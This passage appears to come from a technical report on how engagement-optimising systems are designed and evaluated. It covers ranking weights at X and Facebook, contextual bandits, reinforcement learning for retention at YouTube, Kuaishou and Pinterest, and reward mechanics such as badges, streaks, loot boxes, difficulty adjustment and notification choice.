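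At X, the changes look more like manual adjustments. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight on "not interested" through successive releases, from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, in early December, −55.72. The first two steps increased its size by exactly 10 percent, and the last by almost exactly 5 percent. The weight on likes also rose, to 0.708, while the weight on reports stayed at −234, so the number of likes needed to offset one report fell from 468 to about 330 within four months.

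### Facebook's reactions and X's replies

A single weight can have large effects. When Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. A 2 percent chance of an angry face therefore raised a post's score as much as a 10 percent chance of a like. Milli and colleagues cite internal evidence that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

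In 2018 Facebook changed its weights as part of a move to a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned that the change was helping divisive content go viral and so encouraging people to make it. A leaked company document described research in the European Union in which political parties felt that the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook, and that this was leading them into more extreme policy positions. Publishers and parties are well placed to notice what earns them reach, but they also have an interest in blaming the algorithm, and their accounts don't measure how much users' feeds changed.

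X had a similar problem with replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, because angry replies led the system to show people more such posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) includes Bier's comment in a report on a study of 715 users that also links replies to posts at odds with people's stated values.

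As a remedy, X kept the general weight on replies at 5 but added 15 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. Suppose a friend's post has a 1 percent chance of a reply and a stranger's provocation has a 3 percent chance. Counting replies alone, the friend's post used to score 0.05 and the provocation 0.15, or 0.11 after the reduction for strangers. With the new weight of 20, the friend's post scores 0.20 and ranks first. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no supporting figures. The change doesn't help a viewer whose friends haven't posted, and it rewards an angry argument between friends as much as a friendly conversation.

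### Value, noise and ease of gaming

Milli and colleagues set out to replace some of this guesswork with theory. They describe each behaviour *j* by three properties:

- Value-faithfulness, VF<sub>*j*</sub>, is how much higher the prediction is, on average, for an item the user values more than for one the user values less. Value here means the user's view on reflection.
- Noise, *σ<sub>j</sub>*², is the variance in the prediction that comes from having limited training data.
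- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for creators to increase the behaviour without making a better item.

In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one has the better item. The gap between the two scores has an average of Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* VF<sub>*j*</sub> and a variance of 2 Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*² *σ<sub>j</sub>*². With normally distributed noise, the better item comes first with probability

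Φ( Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* VF<sub>*j*</sub> / √(2 Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*² *σ<sub>j</sub>*²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is highest when each weight is proportional to VF<sub>*j*</sub>/*σ<sub>j</sub>*².

Suppose "love" reactions have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16, and clicks have 0.1 and 0.01. The best weights are then proportional to 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 for loves and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for clicks. Loves separate good items from bad ones by four times as much as clicks do, but clicks get four times the weight because the model predicts them much more precisely. With these weights, the better item ranks first 84 percent of the time. With weights based on value-faithfulness alone, 4 to 1 in favour of loves, it ranks first 77 percent of the time.

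The same rule helps in judging X's large weights on rare actions. If an action is 100 times rarer than another and the model's errors are also 100 times smaller, VF falls by a factor of 100 and the variance by a factor of 10,000, so the best weight is 100 times larger. But errors on rare actions usually don't shrink that much. If they come mainly from chance variation in how many examples the log contains, the variance falls only by a factor of 100 and the weight shouldn't rise at all. In the example of the two posts, an error that moved B's report probability from 3 to just over 5 in 10,000 would put A first.

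In the theory's equilibrium, both creators put the same effort into tricks such as clickbait titles, so the effort cancels out and the user sees the same order as without the tricks. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easily creators can fake a behaviour. The creators are worse off because each has to spend effort just to keep up, and they would do better with weights on behaviours that are hard to fake. More noise can help or harm them, since nobody gains much from manipulation when the ranking is either almost random or almost certain.

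The cancellation depends on both creators having the same costs. If only one is willing to write clickbait, the worse item can win and users lose as well. X behaves as if gaming matters. It gives no credit for views of videos shorter than ten seconds, and Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. The public code doesn't include the last switch that would turn this rule on, so the rule may not be active yet.

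Milli and colleagues then tested the part of the theory that concerns users on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value, and valued each of the other five reactions by its correlation with love. For each month of 2017, they ranked widely viewed links using weights estimated from the month before. They compared weights that accounted for noise with weights based on value-faithfulness alone and with Facebook's own ratio of five to one. The weights that accounted for noise gave the most user value. They also put less misinformation and better news sources at the top, although the formula used no information about either.

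The result on misinformation is more persuasive than the result on user value, because it relies on Facebook's outside fact-checkers. The measure of user value is based on reactions, so it depends on the assumption that a heart reaction reflects the user's considered opinion. The ranking was also the same for everyone, and no user saw it. Creators could not respond to the new weights, since they had already published the links.

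## Learning to maximise engagement over time

Ranking by a weighted sum of predicted reactions handles each request separately. It leaves out what the system could learn by showing an item whose appeal is uncertain, and how today's items affect whether the user comes back tomorrow. Contextual bandits account for the first, and reinforcement learning accounts for both.

### Contextual bandits

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while playing them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied this idea to Yahoo's front page. When a visitor arrives, the algorithm receives the features of the visitor and the available articles, shows one article, and records 1 for a click or 0 for no click. It gets no information about whether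 the visitor would have clicked on a different article.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected payoff lost by not always choosing the best action:

*R*(*T*) = E[Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*\*)] − E[Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*)].

The sums run over *T* visitors, where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the chosen action and *a<sub>t</sub>*\* is the action with the highest expected payoff. If the best article has a click rate of 10 percent and the algorithm shows 200 visitors an article with a rate of 5 percent, the regret is 200 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 10 clicks.

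Always showing the article with the best record so far (exploitation) can lock in a wrong choice after a few unlucky results. Trying out the others (exploration) costs clicks in the meantime. The simplest compromise, called ε-greedy, shows a random article to a small fraction ε of visitors. LinUCB, the algorithm in the Yahoo study, instead explores where its estimates are least certain:

1. For each article it keeps a matrix *A*, which summarises the visitors who have seen the article, and a vector *b*, which summarises those who clicked. *A* starts as the identity matrix and *b* as zeros.
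2. When a visitor with features *x* arrives, it computes *θ* = *A*<sup>−1</sup>*b* for each article and gives the article the score *θ*·*x* + *α*√(*x*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*x*). The first term is the estimated click rate. The second grows as data on similar visitors get scarcer, and *α* sets how much this counts.
3. It shows the article with the highest score.
4. It adds *xx*<sup>T</sup> to that article's *A* and, if the visitor clicked, *x* to its *b*.

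When the features record only which group a visitor belongs to, the score simplifies to clicks/(*n* + 1) + *α*/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of people in the group who have seen the article. Suppose *α* is 1 and a student arrives. Article A has 20 clicks from 99 students, so it scores 20/100 + 1/√100 = 0.30. Article B is new and has no clicks from three students, so it scores 0/4 + 1/√4 = 0.50, and LinUCB shows it. If students keep ignoring B, its score falls to 0.29 after eight more showings and LinUCB switches to A. By then, the trial has lost about 1.6 clicks compared with showing A.

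On a log of more than 33 million events, LinUCB earned 12.5 percent more clicks than a bandit that ignored context, and its advantage was larger when data were scarcer. The same approach can be used to decide whether to send someone a notification. But bandits assume that an action has no effect on the next context, as Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. This assumption is reasonable when the next context comes from a different visitor, but not when it comes from the same person an hour later.

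### A session as a decision process

A Markov decision process includes these effects. It consists of states, actions, rewards, the probability P(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) of moving from state *x* to state *x*′ after action *a*, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. The state is the context *x* from earlier sections, and it has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

In the music feed that Matveev and colleagues study, the state is the user's listening history and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 for a like plus 0.1 times the share of the track played, so a like counts as much as ten full plays. Training aims to maximise the discounted return,

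*G* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

With *γ* = 0.9, a listener who plays three tracks in full and likes the third generates a discounted return of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1.1 = 1.08.

The value function *V<sup>π</sup>*(*x*) is the expected return from state *x* under policy *π*. *Q<sup>π</sup>*(*x*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* first and following *π* afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation links each step to the next:

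*Q*\*(*x*, *a*) = E[*r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*\*(*x*′, *a*′)].

Setting *γ* to 0 leaves only the immediate reward, as in a contextual bandit.

### Clickbait, substance and habit

In the simplest model of a user's lifetime on a service, each visit earns *r* and the user comes back for another with probability *ρ*. The value of a visit is then *V* = *r* + *ρV*, which gives

*V* = *r*/(1 − *ρ*).

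If the service also discounts each later visit by *γ*, the value is *r*/(1 − *γρ*). The table compares three kinds of content, with invented numbers:

| Content | *r* | *ρ* | Value, this visit only | Value, *γ* = 0.8 | Lifetime value, *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Substantial | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Habit-forming | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 14 |

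A system that optimises only for the current visit chooses clickbait. Over a lifetime, clickbait is worth 5, substantial content 7 and the habit-forming option 14, although the habit-forming option earns no more per visit than substantial content. A longer horizon therefore stops the system choosing clickbait, but leads it to choose the habit-forming option over substantial content. The habit-forming option also overtakes clickbait at a lower *γ* than substantial content does, 0.77 compared with 0.88.

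The formula has no term for whether users benefit. Suppose that, on reflection, users would value each visit at 0.6 for the substantial content and −0.1 for the habit-forming content. The lifetime totals would be 0.6/0.1 = 6 and −0.1/0.05 = −2, and the higher return rate would increase the harm. If the habit were instead a daily language lesson worth 0.6 a visit, the total would be 0.6/0.05 = 12. The system would choose the habit-forming option in both cases.

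The example also shows why companies pursue tiny gains in retention. Raising *ρ* from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the lifetime value of substantial content from 7 to 7.8, the same increase as if each visit earned 11 percent more.

### Learning from logs

Experimenting on users with an untrained policy would be costly, so companies mostly train on logs. Q-learning goes through the logged steps and moves each estimate a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

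*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − *η*)*Q*(*x*, *a*) + *η*[*r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*x*′, *a*′)].

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 3, *γ* is 0.9 and the learning rate *η* is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the estimate rises to 2.17. Over many updates, the value of a later event spreads back to the actions that led to it. A variant called SARSA uses the next action in the log instead of the best one, so it estimates the value of the policy that produced the log. A system can improve on that policy by choosing the actions with the highest estimates.

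Feeds show several items at once, so the number of possible actions is enormous. With 300 candidate clips, there are about 963 billion possible sets of six. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reduces the problem to estimating one value per item. It assumes that a user picks at most one item from each set, and that only this item affects the reward and what happens next. The value of a set is then the sum of each item's value times its probability of being picked. Two items worth 10 and 20, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, contribute 3 + 4 = 7.

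A three-week test of the method on YouTube's homepage used SARSA. It replaced the prediction of immediate engagement in the ranking score with an estimate of long-term engagement, and kept the same network structure and inputs. Engagement time, the test's measure of how engaging sessions were, rose significantly.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The REINFORCE algorithm follows the gradient

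∇*J* = E[Σ *G<sub>t</sub>* ∇ log *π*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *x<sub>t</sub>*)],

where *G<sub>t</sub>* is the return from step *t* onwards. With positive rewards, each update makes the actions in the log more likely, in proportion to the return that followed them. The formula assumes that *π* itself chose those actions, but the log comes from an older policy *β*.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten items whose rewards are 1 to 10. A new policy learns from the log of an old one that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. Items 5 and 6 are each chosen 13.6 percent of the time, while item 10 is chosen only 4.5 percent of the time, the same as item 1. Off-policy correction multiplies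 each update by the importance weight *π*(*a* | *x*)/*β*(*a* | *x*), the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policy's, much like the inverse-propensity weighting used for predictions. The new policy then learns to choose item 10 every time.

Always choosing the single best item is a poor strategy for a page with room for 16. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each update by a further factor, *K*(1 − *π*)<sup>*K*−1</sup>, where *K* is the number of places and *π* is the item's probability of being picked in a single draw. For *K* = 16, the factor is close to 16 for an item with almost no probability and 0.56 for one at 20 percent. An item at 20 percent would already appear in 97 percent of sets of 16 random draws, so training can focus on other good items.

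On YouTube, the basic correction increased the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent but had no significant effect on viewing time. The correction for multiple places then raised viewing time by 0.85 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the control for the next test. The "long-term" rewards the system counted covered only the following 4 to 10 hours.

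Importance weights become unstable over long sequences because an exact correction multiplies the weights of successive steps. Ten weights of 2 multiply to 1,024 and ten of 0.5 to about 0.001, so a few logged sessions can dominate training. Chen and colleagues use only the current step's weight and cap it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52 percent. Matveev and colleagues also keep some of the later weights, which increased the estimated reward per session in offline tests.

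Estimating how a new policy would perform raises the same difficulty. Matveev and colleagues use the doubly robust method, which takes a model's predicted reward and adds the model's average error on the logged actions, corrected by importance weights. If the model predicts a reward of 0.30 and the weighted error is +0.05, the estimate is 0.35. The method is unbiased if either the model or the estimate of the old policy is accurate.

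### Designing rewards for return visits

Return visits are a late and noisy reward. Cai and colleagues penalise Kuaishou's system for the time until a user's next visit, and apply the penalty at the last request of a session. A discount factor of 0.95 at every request would reduce the penalty's weight by 92 percent over 50 requests, so they discount only between sessions.

The system divides the length of each user's absence by the length it predicted for that user. A four-hour absence gives a ratio of 2 for someone predicted to be away for two hours, and 0.5 for someone predicted to be away for eight. The system uses separate policies for very active and less active users. In a live comparison with a standard method for tuning ranking weights, it increased app opens by 0.450 percent, daily users by 0.2 percent and next-day retention by 0.053 percent. The gains took about 100 days to level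 off.

Because return times alone give little guidance during a session, the system also receives an immediate reward for watch time and interactions. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. In one form, which leaves the best policy unchanged, the designer gives every state a score *Φ*(*x*) and adds *γΦ*(*x*′) − *Φ*(*x*) to each reward. Over a whole sequence the additions cancel out, except for the starting state's score, which no action can affect. Kuaishou's immediate reward doesn't have this form. A policy can earn it by increasing watch time without bringing anyone back sooner, so the system optimises a mixture of immediate engagement and faster returns.

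Another approach is to reward a surrogate, an earlier signal that predicts retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a Pinterest paper, uses return visits to content that people have saved. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues searched more of Pinterest's data for such signals. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers trained a model to predict these changes from a single day's behaviour.

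The predictions were modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. Clicks and light browsing across many topics looked like good signs, but the association became negative once the researchers adjusted for how many posts people had seen. Saving posts and exploring related ones remained good signs. These are still correlations. Someone planning a new kitchen may save many posts and return often because of the project, and getting other people to save more might not bring them back.

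### Live tests over longer horizons

Pinterest built three kinds of reward from this research and tested each on its home feed. In the results, a "successful session" is one with at least one action, such as searching, saving a post or opening one.

| Reward | How it works | Successful sessions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Credits a post for later downloads and screenshots, with a discount at each step | +0.36% | +0.10% |
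| Shallow views | Penalises posts that people open and leave almost at once, with no useful action afterwards | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | Gives extra training weight to engagement with posts unlike the user's past interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1 percent. Ordinary supervised models can learn from all three, so Pinterest didn't need to replace its ranker with a reinforcement learning system. In later tests on search, related posts and notifications, rewards for deeper sessions raised the main metric for each by 0.14 to 0.25 percent.

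Pinterest's first penalty for shallow views counted any view of under one second as shallow. Overall home-feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were declining among less active users, and that some of the home feed's gain had been taken from other parts of the app. For less active users, a view became likely to lead to further action at closer to half a second. A second version with separate thresholds avoided the decline.

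*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used Q-learning to optimise whole sessions. The researchers built a simulator from Pinterest's existing model, which predicts whether someone will save, watch, hide or leave a video. They trained the new policy on simulated viewers, with the predicted chance of a save as its reward and a discount factor of 0.75. The policy started with the existing model's weights, so it could recommend sensibly before learning anything about later effects.

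In a live test on 40 million users, the policy increased videos watched by 8.85 percent and videos watched for at least 10 seconds by 15.81 percent. Saves rose by 3.69 percent, and sessions with ten or more interactions by 4.71 percent. These gains are unusually large, but the control ranked videos only by their predicted chance of being saved, and a full weighted sum might have been harder to beat.

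Saves rose less than viewing, even though the policy was rewarded only for saves. A session that ends produces no more saves, so keeping the viewer watching makes later saves possible. If each later video has a 5 percent chance of a save, an endless session is worth another 0.05 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 0.15 saves. A video with a 2 percent chance of a save that keeps the viewer watching is then worth more than one with a 10 percent chance after which the viewer leaves. The test covered behaviour within sessions, so it doesn't show whether people came back more often.

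Kuaishou has tried to maximise engagement over months. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) models the relationship between one user and one creator. Each step is an interaction between the two, however long after the last one, and the action adjusts the creator's ranking score for that user. Separate networks estimate the future value of clicks, substantial views, follows and paid gifts. Gifts occur only about 0.01 percent of the time, so the networks share layers to help estimate their value.

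In a live-stream test with over 20 million users in the treatment group, revenue rose by 38.64 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13.43 to 60.31), but the number of people sending gifts rose by only 5.37 percent. If all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32 percent more. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, a version aimed at watch time increased watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent.

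### Practical limits

Exploration is difficult because there are so many possible actions. Pinterest's simulator covers 100 million videos, most of which any given viewer would ignore, so a policy learns very little from random trials. Ben Ayed and colleagues limit exploration to the quarter of available videos with the highest estimated values. YouTube also avoided purely random exploration because it would have produced inappropriate recommendations.

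Simulators learn from the behaviour of people using the old system, and can be wrong about how people would respond to a new one. RecoMind's simulator correctly predicted that users would watch and save more videos, but not by how much. It predicted increases of 2.9 percent in videos watched and 4.8 percent in saves, compared with 8.85 and 3.69 percent in the live test. Errors also matter more over longer horizons. Kuaishou could reconstruct successive interactions between a user and a creator from its logs only 47 percent of the time, so Li, Gao and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state. Their bound on the resulting error in *Q* grows with 1/(1 − *γ*)², which is 16 for a discount factor *γ* of 0.75 and 400 for 0.95.

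Credit assignment, working out which action caused a later reward, is even harder. Suppose someone watches 30 videos and opens the app again the next morning because a friend sent a message. Without further information, REINFORCE credits all 30 videos for the second visit. Such coincidences average out only over a great many sessions. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization*, a Stanford paper, tries to reduce this noise by crediting the most memorable moments of a session, on the theory that these drive the decision to return.

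These difficulties keep most horizons short, and using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself lengthen them. According to Matveev and colleagues, deployed systems such as OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, use it mainly to align recommendations with an existing ranking model, so their horizon is the same as that model's.

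## Choosing rewards for users: points, streaks, notifications and difficulty

Games, learning apps and social networks choose rewards as well as content for their users. They decide when to award points or a badge, whether to send a notification, and how hard to make the next level. In the earlier notation, the user reward is the action *a*, and the reward signal *r* records whether the person played, studied or came back afterwards.

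### Reinforcement schedules

Psychologists call the rule that links behaviour to rewards a reinforcement schedule. B. F. Skinner and others worked out the basic types by studying rats that pressed levers and pigeons that pecked keys for food. Ratio schedules depend on the number of responses, and interval schedules depend on the time that has passed. Both can be fixed or variable.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Example in an app | Typical response in animals |
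|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | after every *n*th response | points for every tenth lesson | fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | after an unpredictable number of responses | a rare prize that any round might bring | fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | at the first response after a set time | a daily login bonus | slow at first, faster as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | at the first response after an unpredictable time | a new message on opening the app | slower and steady |

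The popular comparison of phones to slot machines, which pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, fits some features better than others. Each swipe to the next video may bring a good one, so more swipes bring more good videos. But likes on a photo arrive whether or not the person who posted it is looking, and checking twice as often doesn't produce more of them. Checking for likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule, under which animals respond more slowly. People also behave less predictably than pigeons in laboratory tasks, partly because they form their own theories of when the reward will come.

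Random rewards are riskiest when people pay for each attempt, as with "loot boxes", the bundles of random virtual items that some games sell. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of containing the item a player wants. The average cost of getting the item is $200, but 37 percent of players would still not have it after spending that much, and 13 percent after spending $400. Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on measures of problem gambling. Loot boxes may contribute to gambling problems, or people with gambling problems may buy more of them. In either case, a game that optimises for revenue does not distinguish enthusiasts from people who are struggling to stop.

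### Likes and the timing of posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect how often people post. Their model balances two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. After each post the model computes

*δ* = *R* − *C*/*τ* − *R̄τ*,

where *R* is the number of likes, *τ* is the wait between posts, *C* is the person's cost of effort and *R̄* is their running estimate of the average net reward rate. The estimate then changes by *αδ*, where *α* is a learning rate.

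The two costs balance when *τ* = √(*C*/*R̄*). If *C* is 4 and *R̄* is 1, the best wait is 2 days. A post that earns 10 likes after a 2-day wait gives *δ* = 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. With *α* at 0.1, *R̄* rises to 1.6 and the best wait falls to about 1.6 days. The simulated user finds the best wait gradually by comparing longer and shorter waits, rather than by calculating it.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70 percent of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model that assumed a constant average wait. Instagram users waited about 18 percent less time between posts, or about eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8 and 18 percent.

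Likes and posts could also rise together for another reason, such as a holiday that gives people more to photograph. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received a random number of likes, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

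This is causal evidence that more likes make people post faster, at least over a short session. It doesn't support the popular claim that unpredictability itself hooks people, because the number of likes was equally unpredictable in both halves and only the average differed. Testing that claim would mean comparing, say, exactly 10 likes per post with a random number that averages 10. People also differed a good deal, and one of the four types of user identified from the main data barely responded to likes.

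### Badges

Badges are easier to study than likes because the site sets the target in advance. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models a user who has a preferred mix of activities, *p*, which includes time spent away from the site. At each step the user picks a mix *x*, which may lean towards whatever earns the badge. If *n* lists how many actions of each type the user has taken so far, the value of the user's position is

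*U*(*n*) = *V*(*n*) + *θ* Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *U*(*n* + *e<sub>i</sub>*) − Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*)².

*V*(*n*) is the value of the badges already earned, *n* + *e<sub>i</sub>* is the count after one more action of type *i*, and *θ* is the probability that the user stays for another action. The last term is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix. Once the user has the badge, the best choice is *p* again, so we can work backwards from there to find the rest of the solution.

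Suppose a badge is worth 10 in total, *θ* = 0.95 and every action counts towards it. Ignoring the penalty for departing from the preferred mix of actions, the badge is worth 10 × 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 3.6 to a user twenty actions away and 7.7 to a user five away. One more action adds 0.19 for the first user and 0.41 for the second. The penalty for a given departure stays the same, so users depart further from their preferred mix as the badge gets closer.

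Anderson and colleagues looked for this pattern on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, using its full record of actions from mid-2008 to the end of 2010. One badge rewards 300 votes on questions or answers, and another rewards 600 votes on questions. Daily voting rose substantially in the weeks before users earned either badge, then fell almost at once to near its earlier level. Before earning the second badge, users also cast fewer votes on answers, which didn't count towards the 600.

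Some of this peak could appear even if nobody cared about badges. Someone who casts 20 votes on a random half of days and none on the rest averages 10 a day. They can reach a total of 300 only on a day when they vote, so a graph centred on that day will show 20 votes, twice their average. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) fitted a probabilistic model to thousands of Stack Overflow users and found that badges influenced fewer people than earlier work had suggested, with most users indifferent to them. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also finds that the effect depends on the type of user. The average curve therefore probably combines a strong response from some people with little or none from many others.

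In the model, if users take 100 actions on average before leaving for good, and would naturally devote 5 percent of them to the target activity, the best badge threshold is 75 such actions rather than about 5, because an easy badge stops working too soon. The model also implies that two badges work best when they have equal value and are evenly spaced, and that badges add most to the activities users would otherwise do least.

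In the model, offering a badge never makes a user worse off, because they can always ignore it. This conclusion assumes that the badge's pull is a real benefit to the user, which is the revealed-preference assumption again. The model also leaves out the quality of what people do. On Stack Overflow, users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the 600-vote badge than afterwards, perhaps because some were clicking through questions to reach the total.

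### Streaks and intrinsic motivation

A streak counts consecutive days of use and returns to zero after a missed day. The discounting used for badges shows why this is such a strong incentive. Suppose a 30-day streak is worth 10 to a learner, discounted by 0.95 for each remaining day. After 29 days it is worth 9.5. If the learner misses the last day, the reward is 30 days away again and worth only 2.1, a drop of 7.4 for one day's missed practice. A learner who is ill on day 30 therefore has a strong reason to do the lesson anyway, but little reason to start again after losing a long streak.

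Some learners welcome this pressure because it gets them to practise, but others may do the lesson mainly because they are anxious about losing the streak. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, which explains how the language-learning company chooses reminders, jokes that most people have probably felt a bit guilty about swiping one away. Mild guilt may be acceptable if it helps someone learn Spanish, but a count of completed lessons can't show when the guilt has become harmful.

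Rewards can also weaken the motivation people already have, an effect known as crowding out. In 1973 the psychologist Mark Lepper and colleagues promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing, which the children already enjoyed. These children later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Children who received the certificate as a surprise showed no such drop.

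The badge model can't produce crowding out because it holds each user's preferences fixed. On Stack Overflow, crowding out would show up as users voting less after earning the badge than before they started working towards it. Voting instead returned to near its earlier level, which is evidence against a large effect. But Anderson and colleagues included only people who stayed active for at least 60 days after earning the badge, so the comparison leaves out anyone who lost interest and left sooner.

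### Difficulty and opponents in games

Game designers have long made levels easier when a player seems frustrated and harder when the player seems bored. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) replaces such rules of thumb with one objective for the whole game. Let *V*(*k*, *j*) be the expected number of rounds still to come when a player starts attempt *j* at level *k*. If *w* is the chance of winning, and *c<sub>W</sub>* and *c<sub>L</sub>* are the chances of quitting after a win and a loss, then

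*V*(*k*, *j*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *c<sub>W</sub>*)*V*(*k* + 1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c<sub>L</sub>*)*V*(*k*, *j* + 1).

The game controls *w* by making the level easier or harder. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best permitted *w* for every level and attempt.

Suppose a player who carries on after a win can expect to play 20 more rounds, and one who carries on after a loss can expect to play 21, because they still have to beat the current level. If 3 percent of players quit after a win and 10 percent quit after a loss, the average number of further rounds is 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 after a win and 0.90 × 21 = 18.9 after a loss, so the method makes the game easier. If only 5 percent quit after a loss, the average after a loss rises to 19.95 and the method makes the game harder. The method therefore makes players lose more if they keep playing after losses, whether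 or not they enjoy it. In live Electronic Arts games, it raised engagement by up to 9 percent without a clear effect on revenue.

In games between people, the system can adjust difficulty through the choice of opponent. Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, on the theory that close matches are the most enjoyable. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, instead pair players so as to minimise their combined risk of quitting:

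1. Skill ratings give the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each possible pair.
2. A churn model predicts each player's risk of quitting after each result, given their recent matches.
3. The system averages over the possible results to get an expected risk for each player, and adds the two.
4. A standard matching algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total.

In data from an Electronic Arts game, 5.1 percent of players stopped for at least a week after three losses in a row, compared with about 2.7 percent after two losses followed by a win. The figures were 3.7 percent after three wins and 4.9 percent after two wins followed by a loss. When a player who has just lost twice faces one who has just won twice, their risks of stopping add up to 7.6 percent if the first player wins and 8.8 percent if the second wins. The matchmaking method therefore favours giving players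 on a losing streak opponents they are likely to beat.

Fair matches can even be the worst choice for keeping players. If only the next result affects whether a player quits, pairing evenly matched players is best when two draws carry a lower total risk of quitting than a win and a loss, and worst when they carry a higher one.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, it kept an average of 0.7 percent more of them playing over the next eight hours than skill-based matching did. With 100 waiting, it kept slightly fewer. They calculate that the advantage would grow to 15 percent over 20 rounds, but only about 52 percent of the simulated players continued after each round, so about two in a million would last that long. A more basic weakness is that the simulation can't show whether real players would stay longer, because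 the churn model that helped choose the pairs also determined which simulated players quit. Chen and colleagues point out that the same method could also maximise spending.

### Which notification to send

Duolingo used to pick its daily reminder at random from a pool of pre-written messages. It then built a bandit algorithm to choose the message, with a completed lesson as the reward. An analysis of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days revealed two problems with an ordinary bandit.

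The first problem was that some messages go only to people who would probably practise anyway. Suppose 60 percent of learners with long streaks finish a lesson after message A, compared with 58 percent after other messages. Among new learners, 12 percent finish one after message B, compared with 8 percent after others. A has the higher completion rate, but B raises completion by 4 percentage points and A by only 2. Duolingo therefore compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

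The second problem was that messages lose their effect when repeated, but an ordinary bandit keeps reusing the best one. Duolingo lowers the score of a message the learner has seen recently, and the penalty fades along the same forgetting curve it uses for vocabulary. For example, a penalty that starts at 4 points and halves every 15 days would be 3.8 points after one day and 1 point after 30. In a live test, the new system raised daily users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new learners by 2 percent.

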